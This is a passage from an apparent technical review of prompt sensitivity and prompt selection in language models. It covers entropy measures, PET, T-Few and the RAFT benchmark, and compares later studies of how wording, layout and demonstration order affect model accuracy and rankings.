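Global entropy depends only on how many texts get each label, so it doesn't measure accuracy. On a balanced set of reviews, a prompt that gets every label right scores 0.69, and so does one that gets every label wrong. The measure works because most bad orders produce lopsided predictions, the same failure that calibration addresses.

Uneven classes are also a problem for global entropy. On CB, about 41% of validation examples belong to one class, 50% to another and 9% to the third. A prompt that classified them all correctly would have a global entropy of 0.93, while one that predicted each label equally often would score the maximum of 1.10 but be right at most 76% of the time. The probing set need not have the same mix of classes as the real data, so this exact case may not arise, but the method still favours prompts that split their predictions evenly.

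Lu and colleagues kept four orders because that number gave stable results across datasets in preliminary experiments. They presumably judged this with labelled data, which the method is otherwise meant to avoid. However, they used the same number for every task, and the choice probably had little influence on the scores. In their plots for one GPT-2 model, average accuracy declined as they kept more orders, and keeping only the top one usually worked well.

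In *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures with other ways of choosing prompts without labels. They wrote or generated 100 prompts for each of 13 datasets and ran them on real unlabelled inputs. These prompts varied in wording and contained no demonstrations, but Yang, Kim and colleagues reported a similar overall pattern for different orderings of demonstrations.

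One of the competing methods picks the prompt with the highest mutual information between inputs and predictions,

$$\mathrm{MI}_m = H\Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i p_{i,m}\Big) - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i H(p_{i,m}),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $p_{i,m}$ contains all the label probabilities for input $i$. The first term resembles global entropy. The second is local entropy with a minus sign, so this method prefers confident predictions where local entropy prefers unsure ones.

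For example, prompt A might give "Positive" a probability of 0.9 for one review and 0.1 for another, while prompt B gives 0.51 and 0.49. Both have a global entropy of 0.69. Local entropy is 0.33 for A and 0.69 for B, so choosing the prompt with the higher local entropy would select B, which barely distinguishes the reviews. Mutual information is 0.37 for A and almost zero for B.

Yang and colleagues found that prompts chosen by local entropy scored below the average of all prompts. Global entropy was among the best methods on balanced datasets, but mutual information did better on unbalanced ones. The best of several new variants of mutual information reached 95% of the F1 of the best prompt. That figure may be slightly optimistic, because they compared the variants on the same 13 datasets and left out datasets with very uneven classes.

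Global entropy gave no benefit in a retest on a newer model. In *PLR*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, on five classification tasks with four demonstrations. It averaged 71.2% both with the order left unchanged and with global entropy, and 72.2% with local entropy. Their method, which learns which orders tend to work, reached 73.7%, but it scores the orders on labelled training and validation sets, so this result doesn't apply to a user who has only four examples.

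Both entropy measures also need a fixed list of labels. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* notes that this rules them out for 1,520 of the 2,040 questions in ICLEval, a benchmark for in-context learning, because those questions require free-form answers.

### PET

Pattern-exploiting training, or PET, is a method for fine-tuning a model on a few labelled examples with the help of prompts. It uses a masked language model, which fills in a hidden word from the text on both sides. For a medical task, the prompt might be:

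```
[sentence] Question: Is this sentence related to an adverse
drug effect? Answer: ____
```

The words "Yes" and "No" stand for the two classes. PET trains the model to give the right word a high probability.

The user writes several such prompts, and PET trains a separate model on each. These models then label a larger set of unlabelled texts, and a final classifier, which needs no prompt, learns from their combined predictions. If three models were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time. Real models share many mistakes, so the gain should be smaller, but a combination can still beat its best member.

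Schick and Schütze tested PET without a validation set, using 10 or 100 labelled examples from each of three datasets: AG News, Yelp reviews labelled by star rating, and Yahoo questions labelled by topic. They wrote 23 prompts per dataset, ranging from a bare blank to full questions, and used a small version of RoBERTa, a masked language model. PET consistently scored higher than even the best single prompt, which they could identify only from the test labels.

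Full questions worked best on average, followed by short phrases, then punctuation alone, then the bare blank. This ranking held for all three datasets and both amounts of data, and with few exceptions for other masked models. The correlation between models was at least 0.7 in all but one case. Lu and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.05 between two sizes of GPT-3 for the order of demonstrations. Good wording for a fine-tuned model therefore seems much easier to reuse across models than a good order of demonstrations for GPT-3.

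Schick and Schütze tested how much bad prompts could hurt accuracy by starting with three good prompts and gradually adding others made of random words, with random label words. Accuracy stayed almost constant even when more than half of the prompts were nonsense. Using only nonsense prompts gave substantially worse results in all but one case. Four good prompts did nearly as well as all 23.

Combining prompts explains only part of the improvement. With a single prompt, PET still scored much higher than the average model trained directly on one prompt, so the extra training on unlabelled texts must help too. When such texts are unavailable, a language model can write them, as in Lu and colleagues' method. When Schick and Schütze replaced the real unlabelled texts with ones written by GPT-2, accuracy almost always stayed within one point of the original.

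PET still requires choosing settings, including the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the number of training steps and the number of examples per update. In the tests, accuracy changed little with the last two. The learning rate mattered most, but values common in earlier work gave the best results on all three datasets. Failed training runs are often easy to notice without extra labels, because the model gets most of its training examples wrong or gives every input the same label. Schick and Schütze restarted such runs with a new random seed.

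The advice to write four prompts as questions and keep the usual learning rate comes from experiments scored on many labelled examples. A user with a new task can follow it without a validation set, which makes PET practical. However, this is closer to what Perez and colleagues call multi-distribution few-shot learning, where researchers use labelled data from other tasks to design the method.

### A benchmark with hidden labels

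Schick and Schütze used RAFT to test the method on tasks that had played no part in its design. Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) built the benchmark from 11 classification tasks that people might otherwise give to a research assistant. They include finding unfair clauses in terms of service, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, and deciding which papers belong in a review of research on charitable giving.

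Each task comes with 50 randomly drawn labelled examples, written instructions and a large set of unlabelled test inputs. Users of Elicit, a research tool from the nonprofit Ought, were willing to label roughly 50 examples. Researchers upload their predictions, and the benchmark scores them once a week to limit what researchers can learn about the test labels from frequent submissions. The score is F1 averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

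The protection isn't perfect. Alex and colleagues note that the test labels for nine of the eleven tasks are publicly available elsewhere, though finding them takes some effort and the researchers discourage it. The rules also allow methods to train on the unlabelled test inputs, which PET did.

| System | Average score | How it uses the 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with no demonstrations | 29.2 | Not at all |
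| AdaBoost, a method without a language model | 51.4 | Trains on them |
| GPT-3 | 62.7 | Chooses settings and demonstrations |
| PET | 69.6 | Fine-tunes on them |
| Human baseline | 73.5 | People read them |
| T-Few | 75.8 | Fine-tunes on them |

GPT-3's score of 62.7 is especially relevant here because Alex and colleagues chose its settings without a validation set. They used cross-validation instead, holding out one of each task's 50 labelled examples at a time. Across all eleven tasks, or 550 examples, detailed instructions beat a plain list of labels by 4 points on average, and demonstrations similar to the test input beat random ones by 3 points. Their choice of whether to use 5, 10, 25 or 50 demonstrations was less reliable, because they made it separately for each task, using only that task's 50 examples.

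Alex and colleagues acknowledged that this procedure is not robust with only 50 examples but said it was still one of the best options. The score is probably a fair estimate of what a careful user could get from GPT-3 in 2021. Nobody can tell from the score how close the team came to the best possible prompt, because finding that prompt would require the hidden labels.

The human baseline comes from crowd workers who saw the same 50 examples and instructions. Five people labelled each of 100 test inputs per task, and the baseline uses their most common answer. The workers were not experts, so a score above the baseline's 73.5 does not imply expert performance. GPT-3 scored higher than they did on 3 of the 11 tasks, including one about court decisions. On the charity review, they scored 46.8, lower than the 49.3 they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

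### PET and T-Few on RAFT

For each RAFT task, Schick and Schütze wrote four question prompts and trained three models on each. PET beat the human baseline or came within a few points of it on 7 of the 11 tasks. But one of those 7 is the charity review, where PET gave every input the same label. All but one of the 50 training examples had that label, so the model had almost no examples of any other label to learn from.

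They had to change their standard settings on several tasks. The bank questions needed the most work, since 50 examples can't cover 77 types. They turned the task into yes-or-no questions about whether a given type fits a question, and later trained the final classifier for 5,000 steps instead of 2,000 because it had failed to learn its training data. For the terms of service task, they doubled the number of training steps after PET gave every training example the same label. None of these changes relied on test labels, but making them required judgment that a less experienced user might not have.

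Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, wanted a recipe that would work on any new task without such adjustments. Their method, T-Few, starts from T0, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on many labelled tasks written as prompts. It keeps T0's weights fixed and learns a small set of multipliers that strengthen or weaken signals inside the network. The network replaces a list of signals $x$ with $l \odot x$, which multiplies each signal by its own learned multiplier in the list $l$. The multipliers start at one, so the model initially behaves exactly like T0.

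During training, T-Few raises the probability of the right answer, lowers the probability of wrong ones, and compares answers of different lengths by their per-token scores. It gives the three objectives equal weight, so their balance needs no tuning. Every task uses the same learning rate and 1,000 training steps. Training took about half an hour on one graphics processor and cost around $2 in 2022. Classifying one input then takes over a thousand times less computation than prompting GPT-3 with demonstrations.

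T-Few scored 75.8 on RAFT, 2.3 points above the crowd workers, and Liu and colleagues described this as the first "super-human" result on the benchmark. With only 100 human-labelled inputs per task, the human average has a standard error of around 1.3 points, so the lead is less than two standard errors.

T-Few's developers designed its recipe on nine datasets other than RAFT, using a smaller version of T0. The labels of those nine datasets guided many of their choices, and T-Few scored 72.4% on them, compared with 66.6% for GPT-3. The recipe also worked well on RAFT, where they could not tune anything on the test labels and T-Few led GPT-3 by 13.1 points. They changed the recipe only for RAFT's bank questions, because lowering the probability of 76 wrong answers took too much memory.

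### Later results

Aly, Shi and colleagues (2023) reported a higher score of 77.3 in *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*. They used RAFT's handwritten prompts to fine-tune an 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, a model trained on thousands of tasks, and averaged its predictions over several prompts. In October 2023, a system called yiwise led the public leaderboard with 76.8, and T-Few was second.

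Aly and colleagues also built AuT-Few, a system meant to work without handwritten prompts. It borrows prompts from other tasks and picks the label words by cross-validation on the labelled examples. Its average score of 74.7 was lower than T-Few's, though it beat T-Few on 7 of the 11 tasks. They attribute the lower average largely to a hate-speech task, for which the system picked bad label words. Perez and colleagues had found the same pattern when choosing GPT-3 prompts with few examples, which helped somewhat on average but occasionally went badly wrong.

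The wording of the instructions mattered much less when the model was fine-tuned. In tests on 12 datasets with 32 labelled examples per class, a 3-billion-parameter T0 averaged 64.2 with handwritten instructions, 64.0 with general ones that did not describe the task, and 62.8 with none, although the differences were large on a few datasets, such as RTE. Label words had a larger effect, and choosing one good set by hand for each dataset raised the average to 66.2.

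The RAFT leaderboard has not kept up with newer models. Ought's page for it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows an error message and a last date of November 2023. Researchers still use the RAFT data for other purposes. *CAOS* (2026), for example, uses nine of the tasks and the older model Llama2-7B to test a method that returns a set of possible labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time.

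### From fine-tuning to GPT-3's prompts

Perez and colleagues found that ADAPET, a fine-tuning method related to PET, lost about 4 points when they chose its settings with 32 examples, which suggested that such methods might depend on validation data. The RAFT results for PET and T-Few resolve this doubt by showing that fine-tuning can work well on new tasks with 50 labelled examples and hidden test labels, as long as the user starts from settings that have worked elsewhere.

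Results from fine-tuning are much less useful for choosing a GPT-3 prompt. Fine-tuning adapts the model to the prompt, so a clumsy prompt can still end up working. In-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't compensate for a poor prompt in this way. PET also doesn't show how to identify the best prompt, since it combines several and trains a new classifier on the result.

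Results from several prompts can be combined without fine-tuning, however. Liu and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Min and others that puts each demonstration in its own prompt and multiplies the resulting label probabilities, so the order of the demonstrations cannot affect the answer. Min and others found that this worked better than putting all the demonstrations in one prompt. The user still has to choose a format and label words.

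A user without a validation set also has no good way to measure how well the finished system works, which Schick and Schütze call a major obstacle to using PET in practice. Even if someone held out each of 50 examples in turn and the system classified 80% of them correctly, the standard error would be almost 6 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

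## Whether newer models are still sensitive, and how they are now tested

GPT-3 was trained only to continue text. Developers later trained chat models on large collections of tasks with instructions worded in many ways, which should make these models less dependent on any one prompt. Two early tests found that they were still sensitive to their prompts.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of few-shot prompts, such as colons, line breaks, capital letters and numbering, and kept the demonstrations and their order fixed. They tested ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks, using open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. The best and worst layouts typically differed by 7.5 points. Chance alone would produce an average gap of at most about 5 points between the best and worst of ten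 equally good layouts, each tested on 1,000 questions, so much of the typical difference was probably real. The largest gap was 76 points, for the LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested the effect of rewording the instruction. They had GPT-3.5 write about 200 versions for each of 25 tasks, removed the faulty ones by hand, and ran up to 16 open models on 100 questions per version. On one task, T0pp (a version of T0) ranked first of 11 models with one wording and ninth with another. Model rankings disagreed more for this pair of wordings than for any other of roughly 15,000 pairs, and each score came from only 100 questions, so chance probably exaggerates the difference. But a tiny edit could also change average performance. Replacing "excludes" with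 "lacks" lowered the performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger one by 46%.

Model rankings varied less across prompt wordings on fifteen harder tasks than on ten simple language tasks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder tasks and 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple ones, where 1 means that every wording ranks the models identically. The prompts for the harder tasks also contained an example of the answer format, so some wordings of the simple tasks may have lowered scores by changing how a model phrased its answer. The tasks and the set of models differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the example.

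### Correct answers marked wrong

Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and a chat model would reply "The correct answer is B." Its most probable first token is "The", perhaps with a probability of 0.98. A program that compares only the probabilities of the letters as first tokens might find 0.003 for "A" and 0.001 for "B" and record the answer as A, even though the model would have written B. With a template that calls for a single letter, "B" might get 0.95 and count as correct. Scoring by word overlap can also mark a right answer wrong. If the reference answer to a question about a story is "he drowns" and the model writes "the captain dies in the lake", the F1 score is zero because the two answers share no words.

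Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such errors explain much of the reported sensitivity. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using twelve templates for each. They scored the answers automatically where they could, by probabilities or matching text. They also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each written answer meant the same as the reference answer.

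On ARC-Challenge, the hard set of ARC science questions, the open model Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% by probabilities, depending on the template. Guessing would get about 25%. The standard deviation was 28 points, and with the judge it fell to 0.5. (Hua and colleagues give a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation over twelve templates. They probably meant 1.7.)

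Model rankings also became more consistent. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Automatic scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
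| MATH (competition mathematics) | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, automatic scoring was as consistent as the judge because the program could recognise equivalent expressions. A judge may therefore be unnecessary when the model can write out its answer and the program can parse it correctly. A judge can also add variation. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

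The rankings on GPQA Diamond remained unstable even with a judge, possibly because the four open models are so close in ability there that small score changes reorder them. Adding the three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90.

People who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge. But their verdicts on whether an answer was correct differed across the twelve templates for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random token sampling can't explain the differences. Average accuracy stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

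*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) examined 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks. It found that much of the difference in accuracy between formats came from whether a program could extract an answer from the model's output, which supports the argument about scoring.

Rewording a prompt can also change both the format and the answer. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives the example of a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. With the original prompt, the model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and used the requested data format. After a change in vocabulary, the model still gave the right diagnosis but used the wrong format. After a change in sentence structure, it diagnosed fluid in the lungs. A better scoring program would correct for the format error but not the wrong diagnosis.

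Alkaeed concludes that small changes in phrasing make medical advice from language models unreliable. This is weak evidence about current models, because the models tested include GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and the even older BioBERT. Some of the rewordings may also have changed the meaning. For example, Alkaeed gives "stethoscope" as a synonym for "auscultation", which means listening to the body.

### Reordering demonstrations in newer models

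Hua and colleagues varied the wording and layout of the templates, but not the demonstrations. Li and colleagues kept the format fixed and drew ten sets of demonstrations for each dataset, put each set in ten different orders, and tested each prompt on 500 questions. They measured the effect of order by the standard deviation across orders of the same set, and the effect of which demonstrations were chosen by the standard deviation across sets in the same order. So that different sets could be put in the same order, they sorted each set alphabetically and then applied the same rearrangements to every set.

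On average, order moved accuracy by 2.0 points and choice by 2.3. Some of the results by model, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Order | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek Distill 7B | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Li and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, as the most sensitive to the order of examples, but three models in their full table have larger values. GPT-5-nano ranks first only when sensitivity to order is measured relative to sensitivity to the choice of examples. If its answers vary between runs of the same prompt, some of its 2.3-point sensitivity to order may come from that variation instead.

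The finite test set adds some noise to every model's results. If two equally good orders give different results on 10% of the 500 questions, chance alone produces a standard deviation of one point. This noise affects the measurements for both example order and example choice, so it makes their effects look more similar than they are.

The order of demonstrations may matter almost as much as which ones are chosen, but on average neither matters very much in these newer models. For GPT-3 in 2021, by contrast, standard deviations of around ten points were common. The number of demonstrations may explain part of the difference, since Li and colleagues used between 8 and 28.

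Li and colleagues' results also conflict less with those of Hua and colleagues than the conclusions suggest. When a judge scored the answers, most of the models in Hua and colleagues' test had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1 point on ARC-Challenge as the template changed. Li and colleagues found about 2 points when the order of the examples changed, on different tasks and without a judge. Both results suggest that the average accuracy of newer models is fairly steady. Hua and colleagues emphasise how little variation remains after better scoring, while Li and colleagues emphasise that the order of the examples accounts for nearly as much of the remaining variation as the choice of examples.

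Li and colleagues also searched for good orders by trying up to 128 of them on labelled development examples. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98% of the accuracy of the best order, which they identified using the test labels. For tasks with written answers, trying 64 to 100 orders reached 95%. These percentages overstate the benefit of searching because they don't account for how well a random order would do. If a random order scored 76% and the best scored 80%, the random order would already reach 95% of the best.

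The search worked well with about 250 development examples, many more than a user with eight examples has, so the method is tuned few-shot learning. The orders that worked best on GSM8K did no better than average on MATH, and vice versa, so someone with a new task would have to search again.

Whether more demonstrations reduce sensitivity to their order seems to depend on the type of task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, using five random orders for each set of demonstrations. On classification tasks, accuracy varied little between orders when there were many demonstrations. On reasoning tasks with worked solutions, it varied more as the number of demonstrations grew. Li and colleagues found slightly less sensitivity to order on GSM8K and MATH than on most of their classification tasks, but they used only eight demonstrations for GSM8K and MATH. Which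 tasks appear most sensitive to order can therefore depend on the number of demonstrations.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, without needing a request to think step by step. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer. Another described the model as an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and a third demanded only a letter. These are the accuracies in percent:

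| Model | Simple question | Expert and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

The best models had little room to improve, but a bad prompt could have lowered their scores and did not. Asking for a single-letter answer did no harm, probably because the models still reasoned before answering. Turning off reasoning lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points, far more than any change of prompt did.

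The small distilled model is also informative because it scores far below the maximum. When Ku shuffled the answer options, its accuracy changed by less than one point, but 150 questions went from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right. Shuffling may not have caused these changes, since even with the options in a fixed order, the model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of the questions. To measure how a prompt affects individual answers, a researcher would first have to measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

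Ku did not include demonstrations, which can make a reasoning model less accurate. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that worked examples taken from a dataset significantly lowered the accuracy of models specialised in reasoning. Even with examples written by a model, the most advanced of these models was still less accurate than with no examples. Asking the models to think step by step still helped slightly. The suggested explanation is that the examples distract the model, which has to adapt to their style and format, and provide little information it needs.

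The length of the examples may also matter. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model (one without instruction training), found that longer worked solutions in the examples generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On harder problems, the model's developers left out the examples so that they would not limit how long the model reasoned.

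One demonstration is often still useful when a model answers directly. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), models rated how difficult texts were to read. Adding one example for each level of difficulty raised the rank correlation with the correct levels by 0.080 when the models answered directly, but by only 0.016 when they used their built-in reasoning.

The same example can help one model and hurt another. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) added one solved textbook problem to a prompt about electrical networks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error rose by 73%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 13%. With only 50 test cases, a few large errors could have a big effect on these averages. The share of Claude's answers within 5% of the correct value did not change.

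### What makes a model steadier

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and looked for changes in the models' internal computations that might not affect the answer. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed one model's answer from dogs to chickens on a question asking which of four animals does not lay eggs.

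They hid different combinations of words and measured how much each combination contributed to the score of the correct answer. If a combination contributes $a$ with one template and $b$ with another, the relative change is

$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2},$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the contribution changes sign. In the egg question, the contribution of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.624 to 0.608, which gives 0.03. The contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, which gives the maximum of 2.

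Averaged over the important combinations, the models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Instruction-trained models were steadier than base models, and large models steadier than small ones. Models that use all their parameters for every token were steadier than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of the network. Adding one demonstration also made the models considerably steadier, and further demonstrations helped less. This fits the idea that one example removes much of the uncertainty about what the task is.

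Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed sign or at least doubled or halved. A user would not notice this, because different contributions can add up to a similar total. Models with higher scores on this measure changed their answers more often, so it has some practical meaning, but it cannot be converted into points of accuracy.

Liu and Chu (2026) found in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* that a model's internal representations of two prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer. When they forced the representations to match at one layer, the outputs also became more similar. The template generally influenced the next-token scores more than the question did. They tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that most people use.

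Training on more prompt templates is one remedy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that it generally made small models more robust. Picking one good template for training was a poor substitute, because different models had the same best template on only about 30% of the datasets.

### Tests of the main models of 2026

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test in which rigid scoring is less of a problem. Thirteen models had to answer short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counted the words, so a correct answer phrased differently still passed if it had the right length. Each model answered 100 questions three times with each prompt wording.

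On average over eleven models, "Answer using exactly N words" worked 49% of the time, while "Use no word count except N" worked 19% of the time. GPT-5.5 fell from 63.7% with the first wording to 32.3% with the second. The second wording is awkward, but ordinary changes also mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.7% with the first wording and 35.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N."

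People generally understood the wordings the same way. All five people who checked them agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, but average compliance was 12 points lower than with the plain instruction.

This is strong evidence that wording can still affect capable models when a task has an unusual requirement. However, Zhan and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.5 and limited most outputs to 120 tokens. The result may not apply to models that reason first, since they could draft an answer and count the words.

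They could not avoid every scoring problem. They excluded two Gemini models from the main results because the saved answers were suspiciously short. Their software may not have captured the full replies. In a separate test that required models to output only JSON, a data format, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% with every wording, possibly because they put extra markings around otherwise valid data.

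There is less evidence for the newest models. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature from another planet and scored how novel the results were. Across six wordings of the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Claude scored higher with four of the wordings and GPT-6 Astra with the other two. Each average comes from ten responses, so chance may explain part of the variation, and the scores measure novelty rather than accuracy. One wording also mentioned that the creature had evolved, which could reasonably change the answer.

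*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested how well models follow instructions in very long prompts laid out as prose, plain lists, tables or Markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists). No layout was best for every model and prompt length. Plain lists were the worst layout for Claude Haiku at 128,000 tokens but the best for Claude Sonnet 5 at 512,000.

None of these tests reordered demonstrations. Li and colleagues left out the full-size GPT-5 and the Claude models because of cost, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test on the leading models of late 2026. The claim that order still matters therefore rests on tests of open models and GPT-5-nano.

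### When two models swap rank

The results of Zhan and colleagues show why a single prompt can be a poor basis for comparing models. These are the percentages of answers with the right number of words from two of the models:

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 80.7 | 56.3 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 78.3 | 40.0 |
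| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 59.7 | 50.3 |
| Use no word count except N. | 24.0 | 41.7 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 67.0 | 54.3 |
| **Average** | 62.9 | 50.1 |
| **Standard deviation** | 20.6 | 7.6 |
| **Worst** | 24.0 | 40.0 |

Opus leads by 24 points with the first instruction, but Sonnet leads by 18 with the fifth. With 300 answers per score, both gaps are too large to be due to chance. Opus is better on average and Sonnet is better in the worst case, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a bad result would do.

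An average also depends on which wordings the researcher includes. If $w_p$ is the share of users who would write instruction $p$ and $a_p$ is the accuracy with it, the accuracy that users experience is

$$\sum_p w_p a_p.$$

If 90% of users wrote the first instruction and 10% wrote the fifth, Opus would average 75.0% and Sonnet 54.8%. That gap is wider than the one in the table, where all six wordings count equally. Researchers rarely know what share of users writes each wording, and equal weights are a convenient guess.

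Across all eleven models, switching from the first instruction to the fifth reversed the order of 24% of the pairs in which one model had been ahead of another. Large changes in rank can also result from tiny changes in score. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three versions of each prompt. Some models moved up to seven places in the overall ranking, but a typical model's score changed by only 0.034, compared with a gap of 0.242 between the best and worst models. The moves occurred mainly in the middle, where many models had nearly the same score, and the top and bottom groups stayed the same.

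Giving each model its own best prompt can also change how the models rank. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tried several prompting methods on seven benchmarks. With the best method, average accuracy rose by 6% and the ranking changed on five benchmarks. The reasoning model o3-mini gained less than the others, so comparing the models with plain prompts had favoured it.

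A developer can also gain an advantage by tuning a prompt when competitors do not. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this for a leaderboard where contributors can supply their own prompts. The leaderboard ranks embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults was enough to change the ranking.

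### Average, spread and worst case

Researchers who test many prompts now usually report more than one number. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across plausible formats. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average score for judging a general model's robustness, and the best prompt's score for a company that will use only one prompt in its product. Like any prompt chosen on labelled data, that prompt needs to be tested again on data that wasn't used to choose it. Zhan and colleagues report the average score, the score with the worst wording, the gap between the best and worst scores, and how often models change rank.

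These measures are not yet standard. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that the original reports on GPT-4, Gemini and several other major models did not disclose the instructions used for testing. According to the AliceAI report, the developers chose demonstrations that gave consistently strong results across several models. This is fairer than choosing them for one model, but it does not show how much results might vary for an ordinary user.

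The term "worst case" can mean the score of the worst prompt over a whole test, or the share of questions that a model gets right with every prompt. Let $c_{pi}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly with prompt $p$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\min_p \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_{pi} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_p c_{pi}.$$

A model's score on its worst prompt can be much higher than the share of questions it gets right with every prompt. If a model is tested on ten questions with ten prompts, and each prompt fails on a different question, every prompt scores 90%. The worst-prompt score is then 90% and the spread is zero, but the model gets no question right with all ten prompts. Gao and Gao found a milder version of this, in which reordering left the average unchanged but changed many individual predictions. The worst-prompt score may be enough for a benchmark designer, but a doctor asking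 about one patient has more reason to care about the share of questions answered correctly with every prompt.

### Estimating the spread cheaply

Running 100 prompts on 1,000 questions takes 100,000 model calls. Sclar and colleagues reduced the number of calls with a search method called FormatSpread, which uses half of its model calls to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. To find the best, it starts with a rough estimate of each format's accuracy and of that estimate's uncertainty. In each round, it randomly draws a plausible accuracy for each format and tests the format with the highest draw on a few more questions. It soon stops testing formats that do badly. With GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats cost less than $10 per task on average.

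The gap between the best and worst formats tends to grow with the number tried, so a percentile is easier to compare between studies. If the fifth percentile is 62%, about 95% of the prompts score at least 62%, whether the pool contains 100 prompts or 1,000.

PromptEval, introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), estimates such percentiles for more than 100 prompts from a limited number of model calls. This is possible because the results are partly predictable. Some questions are hard with any prompt, and some prompts work well on most questions. A simple statistical model of this kind gives each prompt a quality $\theta_p$ and each question a difficulty $\beta_i$, so that

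$$\Pr(c_{pi}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-\beta_i)}}.$$

Suppose prompt A scores 70% on a sample of easy questions and prompt B scores 60% on a sample of hard ones. If other prompts average 80% on the easy sample and 50% on the hard one, B is probably the better prompt despite its lower score. A researcher can estimate each prompt's quality and each question's difficulty from, say, 5,000 of the 100,000 possible results, then use those estimates to predict the rest. The researcher can then average the predictions for each prompt and find the median or fifth percentile of those averages.

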